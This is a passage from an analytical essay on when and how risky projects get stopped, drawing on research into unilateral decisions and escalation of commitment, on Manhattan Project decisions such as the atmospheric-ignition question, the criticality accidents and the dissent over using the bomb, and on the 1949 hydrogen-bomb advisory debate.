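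The result depends on people ignoring the evidence in other people's decisions. If everyone else has declined to run an experiment, a scientist has some evidence that it is a bad idea. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, argues that fully rational people would allow for this and largely avoid the problem. Bostrom and colleagues had already calculated how large the adjustment should be, though they doubted that real people could do the calculation. In one version of their model, each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations in a group of two, or 1 standard deviation in a group of four.

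*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers, read scenarios about decisions that one person could impose on everyone. Others, from the general public, played games for money. People usually went ahead too often, as the model predicts. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this held them back when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

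That second finding gives Rickover some support, because sole responsibility made people more careful in roughly the conditions a laboratory director faces. But the finding concerned whether to start something. A director who stops a project is also solely responsible for the lost work, so the same dislike of blame could favour carrying on.

The unilateralist’s curse is one reason why a halt at one laboratory may achieve little. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, expected it to matter most for extreme risks, new technologies and areas with little regulation. Scientists have occasionally stopped together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in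 Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines. No director ordered this safety halt, but it was short and the microbiologists expected the research to resume.

Deferring to the group does harm when the group is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. A laboratory employee who exposes a danger over colleagues' objections is in the same position. A rule against acting alone could therefore silence justified warnings as well as prevent reckless experiments.

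### People who keep funding what they chose

All of these models assume that reviewers judge a project by its prospects. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because one has already put a lot into it, would make people worse at stopping projects than at refusing to start them. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division got the first $10 million, while the others read that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and gave them all another $20 million to divide.

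Students who had made a bad first choice themselves gave the division they had picked about $13 million of the new money. The other groups, including those who had inherited a bad choice from someone else, gave between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision. If he was right, the person who started a dangerous project is the wrong person to decide whether it continues, which is a serious problem for a laboratory run by a single director.

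Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists that failure and a 2022 study with mixed results. The preregistered replications in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's result. The effect of personal responsibility may be real, but it is too unreliable to support much of the argument against directors.

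The evidence is better for the broader claim that people persist because of what they have already spent. Sleesman and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have spent more time and money on a project tend to escalate their commitment to it. In some experiments, however, the projects with the most money behind them were also the nearest to completion, so the two effects were not separated. Finishing a project that needs only a little more money may be sensible. That reason for continuing is weaker when the concern is safety, because the last stage of a project can be the most dangerous, as when a laboratory first switches on a new machine.

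Most of the experiments also asked for a single decision, whereas a laboratory reviews its projects repeatedly. Researchers have found no consistent pattern in what people do after they first escalate their commitment. Some may commit more and others may eventually withdraw, so the experiments are a poor guide to how a director behaves in the fifth year of a programme.

### Groups and successors

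Giving the decision to a board may not correct for personal commitment. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) reports an experiment that gave a version of Staw's task to individuals and small groups. Groups that had made the first choice escalated much as individuals did. *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Whyte, 1993) found that groups escalated more often than individuals, and more severely. Whyte's explanation was that people take risks to avoid a certain loss, and that discussion strengthens whichever way most members already lean.

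The participants in these experiments were students who had just met and had nothing at stake. Members of a real board have reputations and rivalries, and some may have opposed the project from the start. If they approved the project together, they also have a shared decision to defend. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a group will be less committed than an individual simply because it has more people.

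Under the approval model, an outsider's effect depends on how many votes are needed to stop a project. On a hypothetical board of three, two founding members never vote to stop, while a newcomer votes to stop 70% of dangerous projects. If any member can stop the work, the board ends 70% of these projects. If stopping needs a majority, it ends none. Appointing independent members therefore does little for safety if committed colleagues can always outvote them.

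A laboratory with one director could instead replace the director. Advisers on escalation often recommend giving later decisions to someone who did not make the first one. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, tested this remedy in three experiments and found that it can fail. Second decision-makers who felt a psychological connection to the first put more money into the failing programme. A deputy who is promoted to director may likewise feel as bound by the old decisions as the person who made them. An outsider would probably feel less bound, but might take longer to understand the danger.

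### Companies with only one drug

Evidence from real projects suggests that organizations also persist when they have nothing else to work on. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. The young companies were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I trials, which mainly test safety in a few people, to Phase II trials, which look for signs that the drug works. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their candidates went on to Phase III or won approval.

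The young companies appear to have kept weak candidates in development. Guedj and Scharfstein thought that managers at these companies were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug and continued at shareholders' expense, while managers with several drugs in development could drop one and turn to another. The gap was wider among young companies with large cash reserves, which fits this explanation because managers short of money would have had to stop sooner. Inexperience might explain some of the gap, but companies with more cash would not obviously be less experienced.

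These were mostly technical decisions, and the study did not compare directors with committees. It is relevant to public laboratories because they differ in how many projects they run. A laboratory built for one purpose resembles the company with one drug, whoever runs it, because a halt threatens everybody's job. An agency with many programmes, such as ARPA-E, is closer to the established company, and its managers can end one programme without ending their own careers. Given the finding about cash, generous long-term funding may help a single-purpose laboratory postpone a halt. A sponsor could reduce the pressure to continue by promising the staff other work before anyone has to decide whether to halt.

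## The Manhattan Project: what a single chain of command stopped and what it did not

Los Alamos existed to build a single weapon, yet its leaders gave up one of their two main bomb designs within weeks of learning that it could not work. They also investigated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. They were slower to protect the people who handled the bomb material, and hardly anyone left the project when Germany turned out to have no bomb.

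### From a committee to a chain of command

A poorly funded committee ran the American uranium project for almost three years. British scientists sent its head, Lyman Briggs, a report showing that a bomb was feasible, but he filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the government spent $15 million in the three years before it committed to building a bomb and $1.8 billion in the next three.

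The project therefore changed its leadership structure while its goal stayed the same, which makes for a rare and useful comparison. However, the British results and America's entry into the war came at about the same time as the new structure, so its effect is hard to isolate. Briggs's committee was also merely slow, and did not stop any work because of danger.

In December 1941 Conant told the members of the S-1 Section, the committee's successor, that there would be an "all out" effort and explained how the government would reorganise them. According to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, nobody had formally consulted them about this, but most were strongly in favour. They would probably have approved it if they had been given a vote.

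The Army joined the project in June 1942 and put Groves in charge that September. *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (Anders, 1988) notes that Roosevelt nominally headed the Top Policy Group but never took part in its proceedings. After 1943, Groves took over more and more of the committees' decisions. He could go straight to Marshall or Stimson whenever he liked, and through them to the president. He gave many orders orally and had no secretariat to record decisions.

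Groves had less power over scientists he still needed to recruit, because they could refuse to come. He and Oppenheimer first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists as commissioned officers. The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected, and others feared that a military chain of command was poorly suited to scientific decisions. Groves and Conant then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never militarised it, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

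Oppenheimer had several boards to advise him. *Here's your damned organization chart* describes a governing board of division leaders and senior administrators. An outside committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis reviewed the programme in 1943 and recommended adding an engineering division. The scientists thought Groves's rule of telling people only about their own part would ruin the work. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, called free communication inside the laboratory "indispensable". Los Alamos scientists could therefore discuss the whole bomb with one another, although the barriers between it and the other sites remained.

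Holton (1981) thought this openness helped the Americans succeed where Germany failed. German physicists got a crucial measurement of how neutrons behave in graphite wrong, and Holton suggested that their juniors found it hard to challenge a professor who had made up his mind. But Ord notes that British scientists also got graphite wrong and found out only because the Americans told them. Contact with another team may have mattered more than whether junior staff could argue with their superiors.

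### The plutonium gun

Los Alamos at first planned to set off both its uranium bomb and its plutonium bomb by firing one piece of material into another inside a gun barrel. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together, the bomb blows itself apart with little force. The scientists expected plutonium to give off many stray neutrons, so its gun had to fire the piece exceptionally fast. They aimed for 3,000 feet per second, near the upper limit of standard gun design, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history.

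In the spring and summer of 1944, the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group tested the first reactor-produced plutonium. It contained plutonium-240, whose atoms often split spontaneously, releasing far too many neutrons for any practical gun-type bomb. Oppenheimer met Groves, Conant and Compton in Chicago on 17 July, and they agreed to give up the plutonium gun. Oppenheimer then reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Bacher led a new division to design the bomb and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led another to develop the explosives, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

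This was a good technical halt, but also an easy one. The measurements were hard to dispute, and there was already an alternative because the governing board had decided in October 1943 to put more effort into implosion. The gun designers could turn to the uranium bomb, which needed a slower gun and posed no new basic difficulties. The chemists had nearly met a very strict standard of purity that implosion made unnecessary, so some of their work was wasted, but they kept their jobs. The leaders were in the position of a drug company with a second product. The board deserves some of the credit, even though Oppenheimer and his superiors made the switch.

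The laboratory was slower to stop some other work. By the spring of 1944, measurements had shown that a bomb made of uranium hydride would be inefficient, but the programme continued at low priority. The project also kept producing boron-10, which was wanted largely for that bomb, in case another design needed it. Small amounts proved useful in instruments. In contrast, the leaders may have abandoned centrifuges too quickly in 1942. Ord calls this one of the project's few mistakes, because small teams made centrifuges work after the war and they became about 50 times more efficient than the other enrichment methods.

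Ord also describes a radiological weapon that the project abandoned. In 1943 several leading scientists feared that Germany would poison the Allies' food with radioactive material from a reactor, and they began working out which materials would be best for doing the same to Germany. The American work ended after further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it. The work was still theoretical, so the project lost almost nothing by stopping.

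Giving up the plutonium gun also made a nuclear test more likely. Los Alamos was confident enough in the uranium gun to use it without a full-scale test, but implosion was new. In August 1944 Groves told Marshall that it would "probably be desirable" to explode one implosion bomb before using another in combat, and this became the Trinity test.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air had come up two years earlier. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss the physics of a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make more nitrogen fuse, and so on around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to visit Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory and was then his superior.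 Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that he worked on the problem, found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in full in a secret report of 1946, numbered LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works:

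1. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. When two do fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy.
2. Some of this energy passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
3. The burning can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the X-rays cool it.

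Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately assumed that the nuclei fuse very easily. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. They also estimated that heating a big enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, would require the complete fission of some 1.5 million kilograms of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

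This margin matters because the scientists were poor at predicting the size of the explosion. In December 1944 Groves expected the first implosion bomb to equal 500 tons of TNT, and the Trinity bomb produced about 19,000. *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, which Conant wrote just afterwards, describes a betting pool in which the guesses ran from zero to at least 18,000 tons. But an error of this size was trivial compared with the gap between a real bomb and one that could ignite the air.

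Even so, Konopinski and his co-authors ended their report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s and found it less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the figures.

The story that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In the passage, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition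 was "simply impossible". He said Compton had never seen the calculations and had gone on worrying. Later retellings have muddled the number, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe is probably right about the number. The calculation in LA-602 compares the rates at which air gains and loses energy, and it is hard to see how that comparison could yield a probability. But if Compton did set this limit, it was not very strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

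Ord accepts that the scientists took the danger seriously, but objects to how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the reviewers all wanted the bomb to work. He recommends having a second team work on the problem independently and a "red team" argue against going ahead. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing and got an explosion three times as large as predicted. Because experts made this mistake with more knowledge and more time, Ord doubts that anyone in 1945 could have put the chance of a serious error below 1%. But the Castle Bravo scientists left out a reaction, whereas the ignition calculation exaggerated the reactions most likely to cause trouble. A second team would still have added protection for little effort, and collider laboratories later asked outside physicists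 to review comparable fears.

### Who could have stopped the Trinity test

Two presidents approved the test, but neither seems to have treated it as a decision. On 30 December 1944 Groves and Stimson met Roosevelt for a little over half an hour, mainly because Britain appeared to have passed atomic information to France. Roosevelt approved an almost five-month-old report that mentioned a probable test, but Anders thinks they probably did not discuss the test. Truman heard about the project in detail on 25 April 1945, after less than two weeks in office. He asked questions and raised no objection. His staff had by then picked a tentative date. Anders does not mention ignition in describing either meeting.

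In Germany, by contrast, the risk of a runaway chain reaction apparently did reach the head of government. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star. But the German effort stalled mainly for practical reasons, so there is little basis for crediting Hitler with stopping it over safety.

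Although the Manhattan Project was famous for its single chain of command, it left the final decision on the test to four men, each of whom had a veto. Bainbridge (1976), who directed the test, wrote in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* that he, Oppenheimer, General Thomas Farrell and the meteorologist Jack Hubbard were to decide half an hour beforehand whether to go ahead, and that "one dissenting vote was sufficient to call off the shot."

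The rule seems to have worked for the question it covered. Thunderstorms crossed the site that night, and the group postponed the test from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m., partly because rain could have brought radioactive material down on people nearby. But the four were only deciding whether conditions were good enough that morning. All of them had spent months preparing for the test, and a veto would have meant trying again another day. Nobody had a comparable veto when the laboratory considered whether to hold the test at all.

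By the time of the Trinity test, hardly anybody at the site took seriously the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on it to relieve the tension. But when the flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The test did harm people through its fallout. The heaviest fallout landed about 20 miles to the north-east, where the Army monitored few places and evacuated nobody. About 65,000 people lived in the counties most at risk, and later studies have suggested that the fallout probably caused several hundred cancers. The scientists checked a remote danger to everyone more carefully than a likely danger to people living nearby, who did not know the test was coming.

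### A hazard that the workers could not know about

Secrecy had already put workers at risk at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that made the uranium for the bomb. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the episode in a lecture thirty years later. Segrè had visited the plant and seen workers moving uranium solution around in large containers. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes.

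The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and kept less than that in any one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium, so a far smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. In such a criticality accident, the uranium would not have exploded like a bomb, but the radiation could have killed everyone in the room. The workers could not spot the danger because nobody had told them what the material was for.

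Los Alamos scientists calculated safe amounts and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. The Army did not want him to explain the physics to the staff. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if this happened, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how the hazard worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and gave permission, and the engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

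Feynman was a gifted storyteller and the hero of this story, so he may have embellished the details over the years. If he was roughly right, though, the episode supports Rickover's view of responsibility. Oppenheimer's sentence made it clear who would be to blame for an accident, and that person changed his mind almost at once. A single chain of command could fix the problem quickly but was bad at finding it, and the danger came to light only because a visitor happened to see it.

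### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Two Los Alamos scientists died in criticality accidents, although scientists there understood criticality better than anyone else. On the evening of 21 August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was working with only a security guard in the room. He was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it would come to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core. Daghlian dropped one onto it, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

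After the accident, the laboratory set up a committee to review such experiments. The committee required at least two people to take part, with two instruments that would sound a warning, and asked them to plan the work and their response to emergencies beforehand. The staff also began to discuss machines that would let them work from a distance.

Nine months later Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He held two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver instead of using the usual spacers, and the screwdriver slipped. He knocked the upper half away and probably saved the seven other people in the room, but died nine days later. None of the seven had stopped Slotin, the laboratory's leading expert on the procedure. Having more people present exposed more of them to the accident without making the experiment safer.

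Los Alamos stopped doing this kind of work by hand only after that. Its scientists moved to machines they operated from about a quarter of a mile away. Raemer Schreiber, who had been in the room with Slotin, wrote a safety manual for the site in 1946 and a set of regulations in 1947. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) cites both.

The laboratory's scientists already knew of the danger. During the war, Otto Frisch had designed an experiment in which a piece of uranium hydride fell through a nearly critical assembly, briefly starting a chain reaction. Feynman compared it to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. The laboratory's senior scientists approved it anyway, and it worked. Frisch's team had at least planned the mechanism carefully, but the experiment may also have made people more comfortable working near criticality.

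Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came in peacetime, so the pressure of war cannot excuse them. A better explanation is that the people who did the experiments also decided how to do them. Daghlian's group was responsible for working out the precautions for handling bomb material throughout the laboratory. Its members had more relevant knowledge than any outsider, but they were also more used to the risk.

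### After Germany dropped out

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. This removed many scientists' main reason for joining the project. *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes that many of them were Jewish refugees from the Nazis. Einstein, whose letter to Roosevelt had helped start American research, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail.

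Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds. He recalled that his superiors let him go at the end of 1944 on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was his concern for his wife, who was missing in Poland. The condition deprived his colleagues of an example to follow and of news that might have changed their minds.

The physicist Robert Wilson organised a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding it, but attended. By Wilson's account, Oppenheimer argued that the world needed to know about the bomb before it designed the United Nations, because a peace agreed without that knowledge would not last. This persuaded Wilson to keep working, although he later regretted that he had not considered leaving when Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer did not need to silence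 anyone, because he gave people a new reason to finish the bomb as the old one was disappearing.

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, most of the formal objections concerned how to use the bomb. Stimson had set up the Interim Committee that month to advise on this and on postwar atomic policy. A Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence advised the committee's eight civilian members. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

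Seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, opposed a surprise attack. In a report dated 11 June, they argued that it would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Franck and Compton took the report to Washington, could not see Stimson and left it with his staff. Compton attached a note saying that the report failed to consider how many lives the bomb might save.

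The Scientific Panel considered a demonstration a few days later. It could think of none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its four members also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political or military matters. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". So Stimson's staff had sent the objection to people who ran large parts of the project and lacked the information to judge whether Japan would surrender anyway.

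In July Compton asked for a poll of his Chicago scientists, and 150 of them answered.

| What should the United States do with the bomb? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America, with Japanese representatives present, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
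| Give a public demonstration but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll is hard to interpret because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from bombing an empty area to bombing Hiroshima. But even at Chicago, the site where scientists objected most, almost nobody chose the last option, which was the closest to a halt on principle.

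Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein write to Roosevelt, circulated a petition to Truman at the same time. He and 69 others asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms. Szilard also wanted signatures from Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists should not use their prestige for political statements, and Teller did not circulate the petition there. To protect secrecy, Szilard sent the petition through official channels. Compton received it on 19 July and passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was at the Potsdam conference. Truman never saw it, and the Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

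| Objection | What the objectors wanted | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr's proposal, 1944 | Bring the Soviet Union in as a partner to avoid an arms race | Churchill rejected it, although Roosevelt had shown interest |
| Rotblat's departure, late 1944 | Permission to leave | With Rotblat, who had to keep his reasons to himself |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | A demonstration before any attack | The Scientific Panel and the Interim Committee |
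| Ralph Bard's memorandum, June 1945 | A warning to Japan two or three days before an attack | Stimson, who did not change the plan |
| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | Public surrender terms and a chance for Japan to accept them | Groves's office, then Stimson's |

Bohr's proposal is a useful comparison because it reached Roosevelt and Churchill. Ord reports that Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill, who distrusted the Soviet Union, blocked it. A good dissent channel would have put Szilard's petition in front of Truman, but the petition might not have changed his mind.

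Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, went along with its recommendation and then changed his mind. If every member had held a veto over an attack without warning, his objection alone could have blocked it. The committee only gave advice, so the plan went ahead despite his objection.

The Army's orders of 25 July allowed its bombers to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, without another decision from anyone. This changed only on 10 August, after two bombs had fallen, when Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express authority. He told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. He made the decision quickly and alone, but it only stopped further attacks, and the factories went on producing material for more bombs.

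### Structure, secrecy, war or agreement

The chain of command affected how objections travelled. Groves could hold a petition for several days because it had to pass through his office. But a committee advised bombing Japan without warning, and a panel of four eminent scientists then endorsed that advice. A project that consulted more people in the same way would probably not have acted very differently.

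Secrecy is the best explanation for the hazard at Oak Ridge. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of dissent at Los Alamos, where scientists could speak most freely to one another but objected less than their colleagues in Chicago. The Los Alamos scientists were also much busier, since Chicago had finished most of its work. Secrecy did help keep the news about Germany from spreading, and nobody can know how many more people would have left if Rotblat had been free to talk.

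The war gave people a strong reason to hurry and to accept risks they would have refused in peacetime. If the war had been the only reason to continue, the work should have stopped in the autumn of 1945. Many scientists went home, but Los Alamos continued to develop bombs, and the government began to stockpile uranium for better designs. By then some officials saw the Soviet Union as the next rival.

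Most of the staff seem to have agreed with what they were doing, partly because people who disliked the idea could refuse to join, as Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission, did. Their agreement also depended partly on what their leaders chose to tell them.

The Chicago poll gives a rough idea of what a board with more power might have done. Suppose the board had consisted of nine of the 150 scientists, picked at random, each with a veto. There is only about a 17% chance that it would have included any of the three who wanted the bomb kept secret and unused. But 85% of the scientists wanted some kind of demonstration or restraint before full use, so the board would almost certainly have blocked an immediate attack on a city. A simple majority would also have blocked it, but only if those who voted for a "military demonstration in Japan" meant something less than Hiroshima. Without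 them, the share who wanted demonstration or restraint falls to 39%.

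## When a committee says stop: the hydrogen bomb and the particle colliders

The General Advisory Committee advised against the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, and Truman went ahead with it three months later. People often explain this failure by saying the committee could only advise. In particle physics, by comparison, the committees of CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, could not agree in 2000 whether to close a collider, and the director closed it. From 1999 on, several small groups of physicists considered whether new colliders might destroy the Earth, and none advised a delay.

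### The meeting of October 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and several prominent physicists then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and its designers can make the explosion as large as they like by adding fuel. The Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee what to do.

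Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on the last weekend of October. They were Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi, Rabi, the physicist Lee DuBridge, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe, and Oliver Buckley, who directed Bell Laboratories. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

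*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how opinions moved over the weekend. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, noted in his diary on Saturday that Conant was flatly against the bomb. Rabi was on the other side, and Fermi thought the country had to explore the idea and could decide later whether to use it. By Sunday nobody would endorse the project. Only nine days earlier, Oppenheimer had thought it would be folly to oppose the Super, and he later said Conant had persuaded him otherwise. So if one man swayed the committee, it may have been Conant rather than Oppenheimer. The diary does not show whether Conant had better arguments or was more determined.

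All eight members agreed that it would be wrong at that moment to commit the country to an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee's technical reasons were that only exploding a bomb would show whether a design worked, and that the Super might not destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs. The members also objected that using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

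The committee's members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. In an annex to the report, they argued mainly from the bomb's possible consequences. It might become "a weapon of genocide", its fallout might harm the whole world, and owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They did not think an American bomb would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. They also thought that holding back might set an example that limited future wars.

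Fermi and Rabi condemned the bomb more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" in their annex, but their advice was more conditional. They proposed only that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

Galison and Bernstein point out that neither annex addresses the other's arguments. If the bomb had no military value, as the majority argued, it should not have mattered whether the Soviet Union signed a pledge. The members also failed to explain why they had supported slow work on the Super since early 1947. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Commission, complained that there had been a programme all along and he could not see why speeding it up caused such a fuss. He had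 a point, since the slow programme had never received this kind of moral scrutiny and the committee turned against it only when others proposed to accelerate it.

### How the decision reached Truman

The Commission usually decided which new weapons to develop. It referred this decision to Truman because the bomb was so destructive and the decision so far-reaching, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Its members also disagreed. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the bomb "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling such weapons, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

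Smyth, a physicist, argued that a decision not to proceed would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, so he preferred to refuse now and review the refusal soon. Critics could reply that the United States might lose time it could not recover if the Soviet Union was already at work. Smyth answered "I don't know" when Strauss asked him in writing whether the country could risk being without the bomb if the Soviets might be building one.

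The military had fewer doubts. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" that the Soviet Union might have the bomb while the United States did not. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked Truman what moral difference there was between burning 1,000 square miles with one Super and burning them with 143 atomic bombs. Another senator had let the secret slip on television, so Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. The order silenced the opponents who knew most about the bomb, although it also applied to supporters in government.

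Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. In his announcement (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950), he directed the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested the reference to continuing, possibly to protect the Commission from the charge that it had neglected the bomb, and the wording also made a contested decision sound like the default.

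Acheson had wanted the recommendation to say that Truman was putting off any decision on production, but he gave way when Johnson objected. The advisers' report did say that the government must consider whether a programme to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge the larger decisions, according to a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy review that Truman ordered the same day. The programme soon did prejudge those decisions. The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work.

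### Would a veto have stopped the bomb?

The General Advisory Committee had no power to stop anything, but the Commission above it did, at least by custom. Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb, but they chose to send the question to Truman. If they had refused on their own authority in November, Truman could have overruled them, though he might not have needed to, because by late January only Lilienthal was still clearly opposed. Smyth was hinting that he might support the bomb, and Pike told Congress he did not know what his own views were.

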